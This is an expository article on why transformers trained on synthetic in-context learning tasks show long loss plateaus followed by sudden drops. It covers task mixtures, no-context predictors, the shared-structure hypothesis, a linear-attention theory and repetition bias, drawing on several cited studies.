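# Loss plateaus and sudden jumps when transformers learn to infer the active task from context

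## What does it mean to infer the active task from context?

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to improve its predictions by using examples in its input, without changing its weights. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of a prompt that lists the pairs (apple, red), (banana, yellow) and (grape, purple), then ends with "lemon". The prompt does not state the task, so to continue with "yellow", a language model has to infer from the pairs that the task is to name a colour.

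Interest in this ability grew quickly after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers soon began to train small networks from scratch on artificial problems that require it. In these experiments, the loss, a measure of prediction error, often stays almost flat for thousands of training steps (the loss plateau) and then drops steeply (the jump), after which the network uses the examples well. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems took about 35,600 steps to leave the plateau and only about 5,500 more to learn the task.

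### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one; in the synthetic experiments, it may be a digit, a die roll or a vector of numbers. The network first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than replacing it, later layers can use what earlier ones added. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

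Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including it. It converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), uses them to form a weighted sum of the values, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine how much of each position's value the head uses. Heads in successive layers can combine, as in the induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieves information from the tokens that followed them.

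Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, sit between the attention layers. An MLP is a small network that processes each position separately, so it can transform the information the attention heads have gathered but can't bring in more from other positions. A linear map and a softmax then turn the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

Training sets the weights, the numbers inside all these maps. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of sequences through the network, measures the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in a direction that should reduce the loss. For discrete tokens, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over positions and sequences. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 1 on the right token gives a loss of 0, and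 a probability of 1/4 gives ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats. For real-valued answers, researchers mostly use squared error. For example, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) use cross-entropy for a small language model and squared error for regression.

### Tasks as hidden causes

A task mixture is training data in which each sequence comes from one hidden task. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) generate such data by drawing a task z from a set and then drawing the whole sequence from z's distribution. In one experiment, z is a loaded die and the sequence is a series of rolls. In others, z is a vector of regression weights or a table of transition probabilities between six symbols. The network is never given z.

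Probability theory fixes the best possible prediction for data of this kind:

P(answer | query, context) = Σ over z of P(answer | query, z) × P(z | context)

The first factor is the prediction one would make if the task were known to be z. The second is the probability of z given the examples. By Bayes' rule, this probability is the share of z in the training mixture times the probability of the examples under z, rescaled so that the probabilities of all tasks sum to one. If the range of tasks is continuous, the sum becomes an integral.

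Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do something like this without being explicitly told to. In their account, the sentences of a document share an underlying concept, a model predicts the next word better if it infers that concept, and a prompt made of examples triggers the same inference. The formula constrains only the model's output. Han and colleagues naturally read it as two stages, first inferring the task and then applying an algorithm suited to it, but a network could match the formula without containing anything that corresponds to z. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the inference "amortized", meaning that the network learns the rule once, in training, and reuses it on each prompt without applying Bayes' rule to an explicit list of tasks. Experiments have to determine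 whether real networks weigh several tasks or settle on one.

### Three things that go by the name of task inference

At minimum, inferring the task means using the examples to identify the family of functions they come from. Kim and colleagues trained a model on several families at once, such as linear and quadratic functions. During the loss plateau, the model used the examples to identify which family a sequence came from, but not which function within that family.

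Task retrieval goes further and identifies one particular task seen in training, whose details the weights already store. In-context estimation computes the details from the examples, so it also works for tasks that training never included. For example, suppose the training data came in equal shares from one coin that lands heads 20% of the time and another that lands heads 80% of the time, and the context now shows seven heads in ten flips. The second coin is 256 times as likely as the first to produce this result, so retrieval predicts heads with a probability of almost exactly 80%. In-context estimation, by counting heads, predicts 70%. If the flips came from one of the two training coins, retrieval is the better method. But if they came from a new coin that lands heads 70% of the time, retrieval stays near 80% however long the context grows, while the estimate from counting converges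 to 70%.

A single problem can require more than one of these. Han and colleagues built regression problems with 16 inputs, of which only four mattered in any sequence, and these four always formed one of four fixed, non-overlapping groups. Finding the active group amounts to finding a family. The four weights within the group are random each time, so the model has to infer them from the examples. Without noise, a model needs about four examples to determine the function if it has found the group, and may need sixteen if it hasn't.

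*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction in large language models between "task recognition" and "task learning". Task recognition applies what a model already knows and works even without correct labels in the examples, while task learning picks up a mapping that was not in pretraining. In GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition did not improve with model size or more examples, whereas learning emerged in larger models and kept improving with more examples. Both kinds of inference lower the loss, as does finding the family, so a drop in the loss does not show which of the three occurred.

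### Four rules and one example

The loss indicates how much information the network has yet to use. For example, each sequence might use the digits 0 to 9 and follow one of four rules, chosen at random: add 1, 2, 3 or 4, wrapping round after 9. For the query 7, the rules give 8, 9, 0 and 1, and every other query also has four different answers. A model that reads the query but ignores the examples does best by giving each answer a probability of 1/4, which results in a loss of ln 4, or 1.386 nats.

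Now suppose the context contains one example, 2 → 5. Only "add 3" produces it, so P(z | context) is 1 for that rule and 0 for the rest. The sum reduces to one term, the answer 0 gets probability 1, and the loss falls to zero.

| What the model uses | Answers still possible | Lowest loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither query nor example | 10 | 2.303 |
| Example only | 10 | 2.303 |
| Query only | 4 | 1.386 |
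| Query, and whether the rule adds an odd or an even number | 2 | 0.693 |
| Query and example | 1 | 0 |

Each loss in the table is the entropy of the answer given the information in use, and the difference between two rows is how much the additional information reduces that entropy. A plateau at 1.386 is therefore consistent with a model that has learned what the query implies but does not use the examples. A plateau at 0.693 would suggest that the model has only partly inferred the task.

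Sahasrabudhe (2026) tested this arithmetic in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, using a task much like the example. Each six-character string had K possible targets, and a two-character selector in the input determined the right one, so a model that ignored the selector would have a loss of ln K. For K from 3 to 36, the loss plateaued at 1.01 ± 0.02 times ln K.

The plateau's height only measures how much information the model is missing, though, not which information. A model that knew the rule but could only narrow the query down to four digits would also have a loss of 1.386 nats. Sahasrabudhe therefore ran each test batch twice, the second time with the selectors shuffled among the sequences. Early on the plateau, shuffling did not change the loss, which shows that the model was not using the selector.

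The lowest achievable loss on a real curve is also usually above zero. A model usually has to predict every answer in the sequence, including the first, before it has seen any examples. With ten pairs per sequence, even a perfect model therefore averages 0.139 nats. Noise raises this minimum further. Suppose the answer in an example follows the active rule 70% of the time and each of the other three rules 10% of the time. After one example, the rule that matches it has probability 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, so the lowest possible loss on a clean query is 0.94 nats.

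In regression, the equivalent of "query only" is the no-context predictor, the best predictor that sees the query x but ignores the examples. Under squared error, it outputs the average of f(x) over all functions f in the family. Kim and colleagues divide the loss on each task by this predictor's loss, so every plateau is at 1.

### Measuring a plateau and a jump

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, traces the plateau to 1899, when W. Bryan and N. Harter observed that people learning telegraphic code went through stretches without visible progress. Measuring a plateau in a network requires a rule for when it ends. Kim and colleagues define the escape time as the first step, after step 100, at which the mean loss over the latest 100 steps is below 0.8 on their normalised scale. Averaging prevents a single batch with unusually low loss from counting as an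 escape. Sahasrabudhe uses the point where the loss falls below half of ln K, which would be 0.693 nats in the four-rule example. Any such threshold is arbitrary, but moving this one between 30% and 70% of ln K hardly changed the relation between waiting time and dataset size.

The jump itself can take a considerable number of steps. With 20 targets per string, the share of strings that Sahasrabudhe's model had mastered rose from under 5% to over 80% between roughly step 3,500 and step 5,200, so the jump lasted about half as long as the plateau before it. In the linear regression runs of Kim and colleagues, the time from escape to completion was about 15% of the escape time. The two measures differ, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but in both cases "sudden" means short relative to the plateau.

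Plotting loss against the logarithm of the training step can make a steady fall look like a plateau followed by a sudden jump. Every tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width, and the slope of the curve equals its ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so early changes look flatter and late ones steeper. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1.386 to zero over 10,000 steps, the first 1,000 steps contain only a tenth of the fall but fill three quarters of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. The other nine tenths of the fall appear in the last quarter. Hoogland and colleagues divide training into stages using a measure of the loss landscape's geometry. They smooth the curve of this measure and take its slope against the logarithm of time, so their stage boundaries partly reflect those choices.

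One safeguard is to plot the loss against a different horizontal axis and check whether the drop remains. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that, for language models that fill in masked words, the drop remained when the horizontal axis was the size of the weights, their distance from their initial values, or the length of the path they had taken during training.

Novikov notes that averaging over learners or skills with different curves can produce an artificial plateau. Averaging can also hide real steps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that the total loss declines smoothly although the model learns individual tokens in steps, at widely scattered times. Pass-or-fail scoring can make gradual learning look sudden. In the four-rule example, if the probability of the right answer rises gradually from 0.25 to 0.40 while the other three answers share the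 rest equally, the model's top choice becomes right every time, but the loss falls only from 1.386 to 0.916 nats.

### The difference from grokking

Grokking, a better-known kind of late, abrupt improvement, is easy to confuse with these sudden jumps. A model that groks first reaches high accuracy on a fixed training set by memorising it, and only much later does well on examples it has not seen. Seeing this delay requires separate curves for training and test data. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as distinct events.

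In most experiments on in-context plateaus, training and test loss are effectively the same curve. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, drew 256 new sequences at every training step, so the model had no fixed dataset to memorise. Kim and colleagues also sampled new functions and inputs for every batch. A plateau under these conditions means that the model is failing to predict the training data itself. Sahasrabudhe used a fixed dataset, but the model on the plateau had still not fitted its training examples, and the change was from ignoring the selector to using it.

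New sequences can still repeat the same tasks, however. Yan and colleagues draw their training sequences from a finite list of tasks, so a network can store the tasks even if the sequences rarely repeat. Kim and colleagues use new regression weights in each sequence, so the network has no individual function to store.

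## What has the model learned on the plateau, and why do extra kinds of task shorten it?

The loss can be flat because a model has learned nothing or because it has learned all it can without using the examples. To find out which, Kim and colleagues worked out what the best predictor that ignores the examples would output, then compared the model's output with it during training. They also found that mixing more kinds of task into the training data shortens the plateau, often drastically, and ran several experiments to find out why.

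### Seven families of functions

Each training sequence in the study pairs 120 inputs with the values of one hidden function f. At each position, the model predicts f(x) for the current input x from the earlier pairs. The training loss averages over all 120 predictions, while the test error covers only the last one, for which the model has 119 complete examples.

Four of the families have real-valued outputs. Their inputs are vectors of independent standard normal numbers, with ten numbers per vector in the main comparison. A linear function is w·x, a weighted sum of the coordinates, with new weights w in each sequence. A sparse linear function is the same except that only three of the weights are non-zero. A LeakyReLU function computes w·x and halves the result if it is negative. A quadratic function is a weighted sum of all products of two coordinates, xᵀWx, with a new matrix W in each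 sequence.

The other three families are parities. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and each function multiplies the entries at certain hidden positions. Sparse Parity(2) uses two positions, Sparse Parity(3) uses three, and plain Parity can use any number.

The 12-layer transformer follows the GPT-2 design, with vectors of width 256. Each training step used 64 sequences, split among the run's families. A run on linear regression alone therefore had 64 linear sequences per step, while a run on six families had about 11 of them. One would expect mixing to slow learning on every family, since each family gets fewer sequences per step and the model has more to learn.

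### What the model outputs on the plateau

For a family with real-valued outputs, the no-context predictor is

g\*(x) = argmin over g of E[(g(x) − f(x))²] = E[f(x)]

The first expectation is over functions and inputs, and the second is over functions only, with x held fixed. The equality holds because the constant with the smallest mean squared distance from a random quantity is its mean.

If the weights of a linear function are drawn from w ~ N(μ, I), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1 in each coordinate, then g\*(x) = μ·x. For example, if every entry of μ is −0.5, the predictor outputs minus half the sum of the coordinates. Its mean squared error in ten dimensions is 10, because each weight contributes one unit of variance that only the examples could remove. A model that always output zero would have an error of 12.5. On the normalised scale these errors are 1 and 1.25, so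 a model whose loss plateaus at 1 has already learned the average function of the family.

Kim and colleagues used non-zero means because, with μ = 0, the no-context predictor for linear and quadratic functions is zero everywhere, and a model that output zero because it had learned nothing would pass the test. They measured the squared distance between the model's last output and g\*(x), and found that it was close to zero during the plateau.

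Parity gives a second check. In Sparse Parity(2) on ten entries, the no-context predictor takes a majority vote over the 45 possible pairs of positions. If the query contains a single −1, the 36 pairs that avoid it give +1 and the other nine give −1, so guessing +1 is right 80% of the time. If the query has five of each sign, 25 pairs give −1 and 20 give +1, so guessing −1 is right 56% of the time. Averaged over all 1,024 possible queries, the vote is right 55.5% of the time. The model's accuracy on the plateau was about 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

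### The family comes before the function

In runs on several families, the model's output matched the no-context predictor of the family that had generated the sequence. One of these runs, which mixed linear functions with Sparse Parity(2), is weak evidence of inference from context, because a query of +1s and −1s already identifies the family. Another run mixed linear functions with mean weight −0.5 and quadratic functions with mean weight 0.5, whose inputs look the same. A model without information about the family would do best to output a blend of the two predictors. This model output the right one for each sequence, so it must have used the examples. Kim and colleagues' name for this stage, "no-context learning", is therefore a little misleading.

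Telling the two families apart may not be hard, however. In this mixture, the outputs of a linear function average zero over many inputs, while those of a quadratic function usually average above zero. The average of the outputs in the context, ignoring which input produced each one, would already be evidence for one family over the other. Learning to take this average is probably far easier than learning to fit a function.

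Large language models seem to go through a similar stage. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia, a family of open language models, at 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. At 19 checkpoints for each size, the experimenters replaced every attention head's contribution with an average that depends on the context but ignores the order of its tokens. Early in training, this hardly changed the next-token loss. Later, the difference in loss rose sharply as context-specific computation appeared. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) also places plateaus near simpler predictors, which in that study use fewer of the preceding symbols than the full solution does.

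These results suggest that task selection begins before the jump. In the linear and quadratic mixture, the model distinguished the families while the loss was still flat. At the jump, it gained the ability to work out the particular function. The regression families have new weights in every sequence, so the model must estimate them in context.

Sparse parity is less clear. With only 45 or 120 possible functions, each one recurs many times in training, so a model could solve the task by recognising a stored function. The jump on parity might then be the point where the model starts selecting among functions rather than families. The match between its output and g\*(x) during the plateau shows only that it hadn't started doing this yet. Runs on a single family also have a plateau, although there is no family to identify, so learning to identify the family can't be what ends every plateau.

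### How much faster the mixtures escape

Kim and colleagues trained models on combinations of six of the families, leaving out plain Parity, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table gives the mean escape time, in thousands of steps, across the mixtures of each size that contain a given family.

| Families in the mixture | Linear | Sparse linear | Quadratic | LeakyReLU | Sparse Parity(2) | Sparse Parity(3) |
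|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 9.7 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 26.5 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Linear regression escaped the plateau about 19 times sooner in the mixture of six tasks than when trained alone. Only a sixth of each mixed batch was linear, so the reduction in linear data was larger still, from 2.3 million sequences before escape to roughly 20,000. The sparse parities did not escape within a million steps when trained alone, but did so after a few thousand in the full mixture.

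Training on a mixture shortens the plateau even for the easiest family. Of the families trained alone, LeakyReLU left the plateau soonest, at 9,700 steps. In the mixture of six, it left at step 1,900 on average, and all the families had left by step 3,200 on average. The easiest family may help the others by leaving first, but that doesn't explain why it also speeds up. The gains level off as more families are added, and LeakyReLU was slightly slower with four or five families than with three.

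The single-family times call for some caution because the time for linear regression varied widely between runs. In a further comparison, one of five families supplied half of the data and each of the others an eighth. Quadratic regression took 10,200 steps to escape alone and 2,400 in this uneven mixture. The sparse parities again did not escape alone, but in the mixture they escaped after 2,400 and 3,000 steps. Linear regression, however, took only 2,800 steps alone, against 35,600 in the main comparison, and mixing reduced this only to 2,000. Another linear run in the study, whose weights were used in a later experiment, escaped at around 19,000 steps. Whether settings or chance produced these differences, the nineteenfold speed-up is not a stable figure. The result for the parities is more reliable because the model escaped within the length of the run only when trained on the mixture.

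Kim and colleagues repeated some of the pairings with Mamba and Hyena, two sequence models that don't use standard attention, and these also left the plateau sooner on mixtures. An explanation based only on how attention heads form would not cover these models.

Extra tasks also shorten the plateau when the examples are made of words. In a task called WordSelection(4), each example lists four words and gives one of them as the answer, and the model has to infer from five examples which position to pick. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch on this task alone stayed on the plateau for more than 180,000 steps. Adding a version with two words per example cut this to 3,200. Adding a task that sums word lengths also shortened the plateau, which is more surprising because that task has little to do with choosing a word.

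The one clear exception in the study is Regbench, a task in which a random automaton (a machine that moves between a few states and emits a symbol at each move) generates the sequence. Training on Regbench and quadratic regression together shortened the plateau for quadratic regression but not for Regbench, so Kim and colleagues describe their finding as a general tendency.

Other groups have seen the same tendency. *How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?* (2024) reports that models trained on several function classes, with a schedule for introducing them, reached the lowest possible error on some classes where no single-class model converged. On other classes, they matched single-class models with a ninth of the training data. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the shorter plateau in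 a smaller, six-layer GPT-2 model, using linear, sparse linear and LeakyReLU functions. It also notes that researchers use "task diversity" for both the number of functions from one family and the number of families. The speed-up described here concerns the number of families.

### The shared-structure hypothesis

Kim and colleagues propose that to learn each family, a model must learn a structure C that all the families share and a part specific to that family. They think the plateau is the time the model takes to learn C. Training on several families gives the model several "views" of C at once, which makes C easier to learn. Once the model has learned C, it learns the family-specific parts quickly, so the loss drops quickly.

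The hypothesis predicts that a model which has just escaped the plateau on one family should escape quickly on another. To test this, the researchers saved the weights of single-family models as they left the plateau, at about 19,000 steps for linear, 12,000 for quadratic and 7,000 for sparse linear regression. They had no saved model for the parities, because models trained on a parity family alone never escaped. When they trained each saved model on the other families, the plateaus were shorter. The time to finish learning also fell, though less consistently. Similarly, models saved after learning the easier word tasks escaped sooner on WordSelection(4).

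Some of this transfer is unsurprising, because a model that can fit any linear function has little left to learn about sparse ones. Transfer between linear and quadratic regression requires something more general. The experiment may also be flawed, because almost any earlier training might help. For example, a trained model may have larger weights than a new one, or better ways of reading numbers from its input.

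### More than an induction head

The next experiment addresses this worry and tests the most obvious candidate for C. Researchers had linked the escape from the plateau to the formation of induction heads, the circuits that look up earlier occurrences of the current token. Kim and colleagues designed a retrieval task for which a model needs exactly this kind of circuit.

The task uses 1,024 fixed keys, each with four possible values. Each sequence shows 119 of the keys, each followed by one of its four values, chosen at random. The sequence then repeats one of those keys, and the model must output the value that followed it earlier. A model could store the four candidates in its weights, but only the sequence shows which one is correct this time. One version uses real-valued keys, like the regression inputs, and the other uses strings of +1s and −1s.

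Models took about 50,000 steps to escape the plateau on the real-valued version of the retrieval task and 105,000 on the other. Starting from these weights did not significantly shorten the plateau on regression or parity. So a long training run on similar inputs is not enough to provide the benefit of starting from a saved regression model. If models solve the retrieval task with an induction head, as the task's design suggests, the shared structure is more than that circuit.

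The tasks make this plausible. Real-valued regression inputs practically never repeat, so there is no earlier occurrence to find. With strings of ten +1s and −1s, the chance that a given query appeared among the previous 119 inputs is about 11%. A perfect induction head would supply the answer in those cases, but the model would have to guess in the rest.

The retrieval result also narrows down what C could be. To solve retrieval, a model has to connect each key to the value beside it, so C is probably not the pairing of inputs with outputs either. But retrieval depends on only one relevant example, whereas regression and parity require the model to combine evidence from many, which makes that ability a reasonable candidate for C. This is a guess from the design of the tasks; Kim and colleagues suggest only that C involves some algorithmic component. Their retrieval task also reuses the same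 1,024 keys throughout training. A circuit tuned to those keys might work poorly on new inputs, in which case the experiment would understate how much a general induction head could help.

### Shared structure without in-context learning

If several views of a common structure make it easier to learn, the effect should also appear in a network that doesn't process sequences of examples. Kim and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary two-layer network to imitate a target function of the form Uσ(Ax). The matrix A extracts a small number of features from a 150-dimensional input x, σ is a sigmoid function, and each row of U combines the features into one output. All the outputs share A, which corresponds to C.

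In the single-task version, every row of U came from the same normal distribution, while in the multi-task version each row came from a distribution with its own mean. The plateau was much shorter in the multi-task version across different numbers of features, outputs and hidden units. Intuitively, rows with a common mean all combine the features in a similar way, so the output errors mostly carry information about that one combination. Rows with different means expose different combinations, which the network can use to separate the features.

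The toy model provides little evidence about what transformers share between regression and parity, but other work supports its main premise. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities, which the inputs identified only by number. The models had to store the cities' locations in their weights, so this is not in-context learning. They failed to learn one of the seven tasks, deciding whether two line segments between cities cross, when trained on it alone. They learned it when it was paired with any of the other six. Park speculates that the companion task builds a representation of the coordinates, which the crossing task can then use.

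*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Hoover and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the tasks must share something or whether variety is enough. It used nested arithmetic expressions and measured the smallest model that could learn a task, not the escape time. Training on modular addition together with modular multiplication reduced the model size needed for addition by a factor of about 2.5. Pairing addition with a version that alternates plus and minus signs gave no benefit, even though the two procedures look much alike.

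Both and colleagues then shuffled the addition table, so that each pair of numbers had an arbitrary sum. Learning to find maxima and medians had helped the model learn real addition, apparently by teaching it the order of the numbers. The same tasks made the shuffled table harder to learn, and the model needed about twice as many parameters as without them. Variety alone therefore doesn't help, at least on this measure. If the same holds for plateaus, the families in the main experiment must have had something substantial in common, and Regbench may need a further step that quadratic regression doesn't teach.

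A common structure can also reduce the number of examples a trained model needs in its context. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, trained one transformer on a 21-dimensional family of quadratic polynomials and another on a hidden two-dimensional part of that family. On new functions from the hidden part, the second model had an error of 0.078 after four examples, against 0.667 for the first. A standard regression method that fitted all 21 coefficients to each prompt needed 20 examples to do better than 0.078. This benefit is different from a shorter plateau and comes from narrowing the family, whereas Kim and colleagues broadened the mixture.

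### A theory, and how much of the speed-up it explains

Kwon and colleagues offer a mathematical account in a much simpler setting, a single layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax) trained on linear regression. Their two tasks differ in the directions along which the weight vector w can vary, though some directions belong to both.

The simplified model first computes c, the average of yx over the examples, where y is the output for input x. With normally distributed inputs and many examples, c is close to w. To predict well, the model must then learn to pass on each relevant direction of c at full strength. The strength for direction i is vλᵢ², where training adjusts v and λᵢ. At strength 0 the model ignores that direction of c, and at strength 1 it uses it fully. Because w averages zero across tasks in this setting, a model with all strengths at 0 outputs the no-context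 predictor.

During training, λᵢ changes as

τ dλᵢ/dt = σᵢ (1 − vλᵢ²) vλᵢ

Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate and σᵢ is the variance of w along direction i. Since v and λᵢ both start near zero, their product is tiny and growth is very slow at first, which produces the plateau. With a single task, the plateau's length is roughly inversely proportional to the initial size of the weights.

Directions that belong to both tasks vary in every sequence, while those that belong to one task vary in only half. The shared directions therefore have twice the variance, and λᵢ grows twice as fast along them in relative terms. They reach full strength when the others have barely grown. By then v, which all directions have in common, is already large, so the remaining directions catch up quickly. Kwon and colleagues derive the timing partly by assuming a relation between the two groups of directions,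 and their simulations agree well with it.

They compare this mixture with a single task that covers the same directions with equal variance. For small initial weights, the ratio of the two growth times is approximately

(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ)

where κ measures the overlap, from 0 for no shared directions to 1 for identical tasks. The ratio is 1 at both ends, so mixing helps only if the tasks overlap but also differ. This fits the shared-structure hypothesis. But the ratio never falls below about 0.83, which is a saving of 17%. In the main experiment of Kim and colleagues, linear regression saved 95%.

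The comparison isn't exact, because Kim and colleagues compared each mixture with its own component families, not with one broad task. More importantly, the task distribution enters the equation above only through the variances σᵢ, so a single family whose weights varied more in some directions than in others would speed up by the same amount. The theory explains how an uneven distribution of tasks can shorten a plateau even if the model doesn't distinguish two kinds of task.

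Kwon and colleagues found the predicted order of learning in GPT-2. They trained it on a mixture of linear regression with ten weights and sparse regression in which five of the ten were always zero. The sparse functions use only directions that both tasks share. Test loss on the sparse functions fell first, when the overall plateau ended, and test loss on full linear regression fell shortly afterwards. Part of this delay could be because five weights are easier to estimate than ten.

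None of this readily explains the most striking entries in the table of escape times. Linear functions and parities have no weight directions in common, yet a model that failed to learn parities alone in a million steps learned them in a few thousand when they were mixed with other families. The tasks must share a way of computing with examples, which a theory can't capture if it lets tasks overlap only in the directions of their weights.

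## Do repeated outputs hold the model on the plateau?

Early in training, transformers often output the same token over and over. Gopalani and Hu found this repetition bias in small models trained on algorithmic tasks, where it appeared soon after training began and started to fade while the loss was still flat. Their experiments suggest that the loss stays high because the model is slow to learn which positions to attend to, not because its outputs repeat.

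Each of their models learned a single rule that applied to every sequence, so it had no hidden task to infer. These runs plateaued because the models had difficulty learning to carry out the rule.

### Adding neighbouring numbers

In the main task, the moving-window sum, a sequence consists of 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, a separator and 16 answers. The first answer copies the first number. Every later answer is the sum of the number in the same place and the one before it, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). With only five numbers, a sequence might be:

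4, 9, 12, 3, 16, separator, 4, 13, 4, 15, 2

The third answer, for example, is 9 + 12 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4.

To predict an answer, the model has to find two numbers and add them. Finding only one barely lowers the loss. With neither number, 17 answers are nearly equally likely, and the loss is 2.83 nats. With one number, the model can rule out only one answer, because the other number is never 0, and the loss falls to 2.77 nats. Eliminating the rest of the loss requires finding both numbers and adding them correctly.

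The model has one layer and one head of linear attention, which has no softmax, so its weights can be negative. Gopalani and Hu chose this design because earlier researchers had blamed the softmax for vanishing gradients, which could themselves have delayed learning. The plateau still appeared without the softmax, and adding one made it longer. It also appeared with up to six layers, with several heads, and with a different optimiser.

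During the plateau, the model gets the first answer right and does poorly on the rest. Gopalani and Hu call this a partial solution and found similar ones in other tasks. A model learning to add numbers of up to four digits first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. A model learning to rearrange a list in a given order first output the right items in the wrong order. An earlier paper, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani et al.), describes a transformer that was trained to fill in missing matrix entries and copied its masked input until the loss dropped.

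### Repeated tokens and parallel hidden states

To measure repetition, Gopalani and Hu count how often an answer equals the next one:

ρ = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ₊₁]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If a model completed the short sequence above with 4, 13, 13, 13, 13, three of the four neighbouring pairs would match, so ρ would be 0.75. In the correct answers to the full task, only about 6% of pairs match by chance. The model's ρ was low before training and rose to about 0.8 within roughly 50 steps, so training creates the bias.

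The hidden states became alike at the same time. Their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths and equals 1 when they point in the same direction, rose to about 0.95 when averaged over all pairs of answer positions except the first. This representation collapse was absent at the start of training and arose at the attention layer. The vectors leaving that layer became nearly parallel and much longer, but the vectors entering it did not become parallel. The attention layer was apparently adding nearly the same large vector at every position.

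Collapse largely accounts for the repetition. Before the final linear map, the model rescales each hidden state to a standard size, so nearly parallel states produce nearly the same probabilities. Gopalani and Hu generate answers by taking the most probable token at each step, so these similar probabilities usually yield the same token.

The repetition may also arise because the model can't yet use the input numbers. Such a model does best to give the same probabilities at every position after the first, and always picking the most likely token then produces a string of identical tokens. Another of their tasks, counting how often each item occurs in a list of 16 items drawn from 12 types, fits this explanation. The most likely count for any item is two, with a probability of about 37%, so a model that ignored the list would answer "two" throughout. Early in training, nearly 100% of neighbouring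 answers matched. The repeated outputs could therefore come from a no-context predictor like the one Kim and colleagues found on their plateaus.

Gopalani and Hu also checked whether the model was just exaggerating repeats in its training data. In the prefix-sum task, each answer is the running total of the inputs modulo 17, so the inputs 4, 9, 12, 3, 16 give 4, 13, 8, 11, 10. Because no input is 0, neighbouring answers always differ. The repetition frequency did not rise much at any point in training, but the model still used only a few distinct tokens in each sequence. They measured this with the entropy of the tokens in a sequence:

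H = Σ pₖ ln(1/pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the answers that are token k. Sixteen different answers would give an entropy of 2.77, while alternating between two tokens would give 0.69. The entropy of the model's answers quickly fell far below that of the correct ones, and the cosine similarity reached 0.8. So repetition bias does not require repeats in the data. The pattern of repetition again fits a model that ignores the inputs, since such a model could learn that the next answer never equals the last and alternate between a few tokens.

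### Attention improves before the loss falls

In the moving-window task, a model that has learned the rule attends mainly to the one or two numbers each answer depends on. Gopalani and Hu track its approach to this pattern with the attention progress measure:

APM = Σ over correct pairs of |Aᵢⱼ| / Σ over all pairs of |Aᵢⱼ|

Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and a pair is correct if the answer at i depends on the number at j. For example, if the weights for one answer are 0.5 and −0.2 on the correct numbers and 0.2 and −0.1 elsewhere, the measure is 0.7. Attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens would give a measure of about 0.08 on the answer positions.

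The attention progress measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, much more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely changed, but the measure increased noticeably and both repetition and collapse declined. These observations alone don't establish which of these changes drives the others.

Gopalani and Hu tested this by altering parts of the model. In one set of runs, they multiplied the correct attention weights by a constant c for every answer except the first. In another, they copied parts of a fully trained model into a new one, kept those parts fixed and trained the rest from scratch.

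| Change | Loss plateau | Repetition and collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights × 10 from the start | Shorter | Less repetition; similarity peaks briefly near 0.6 |
| Correct weights × 0.2 or 0.5 from the start | Longer | Both last longer |
| Trained embeddings, queries and keys | No significant plateau | Slight; similarity about 0.45 |
| Trained embeddings and all attention weights | No significant plateau | Slight; similarity about 0.15 |
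| Trained MLP | Remains | Remain |
| Trained embeddings and output map | Remains | Remain |

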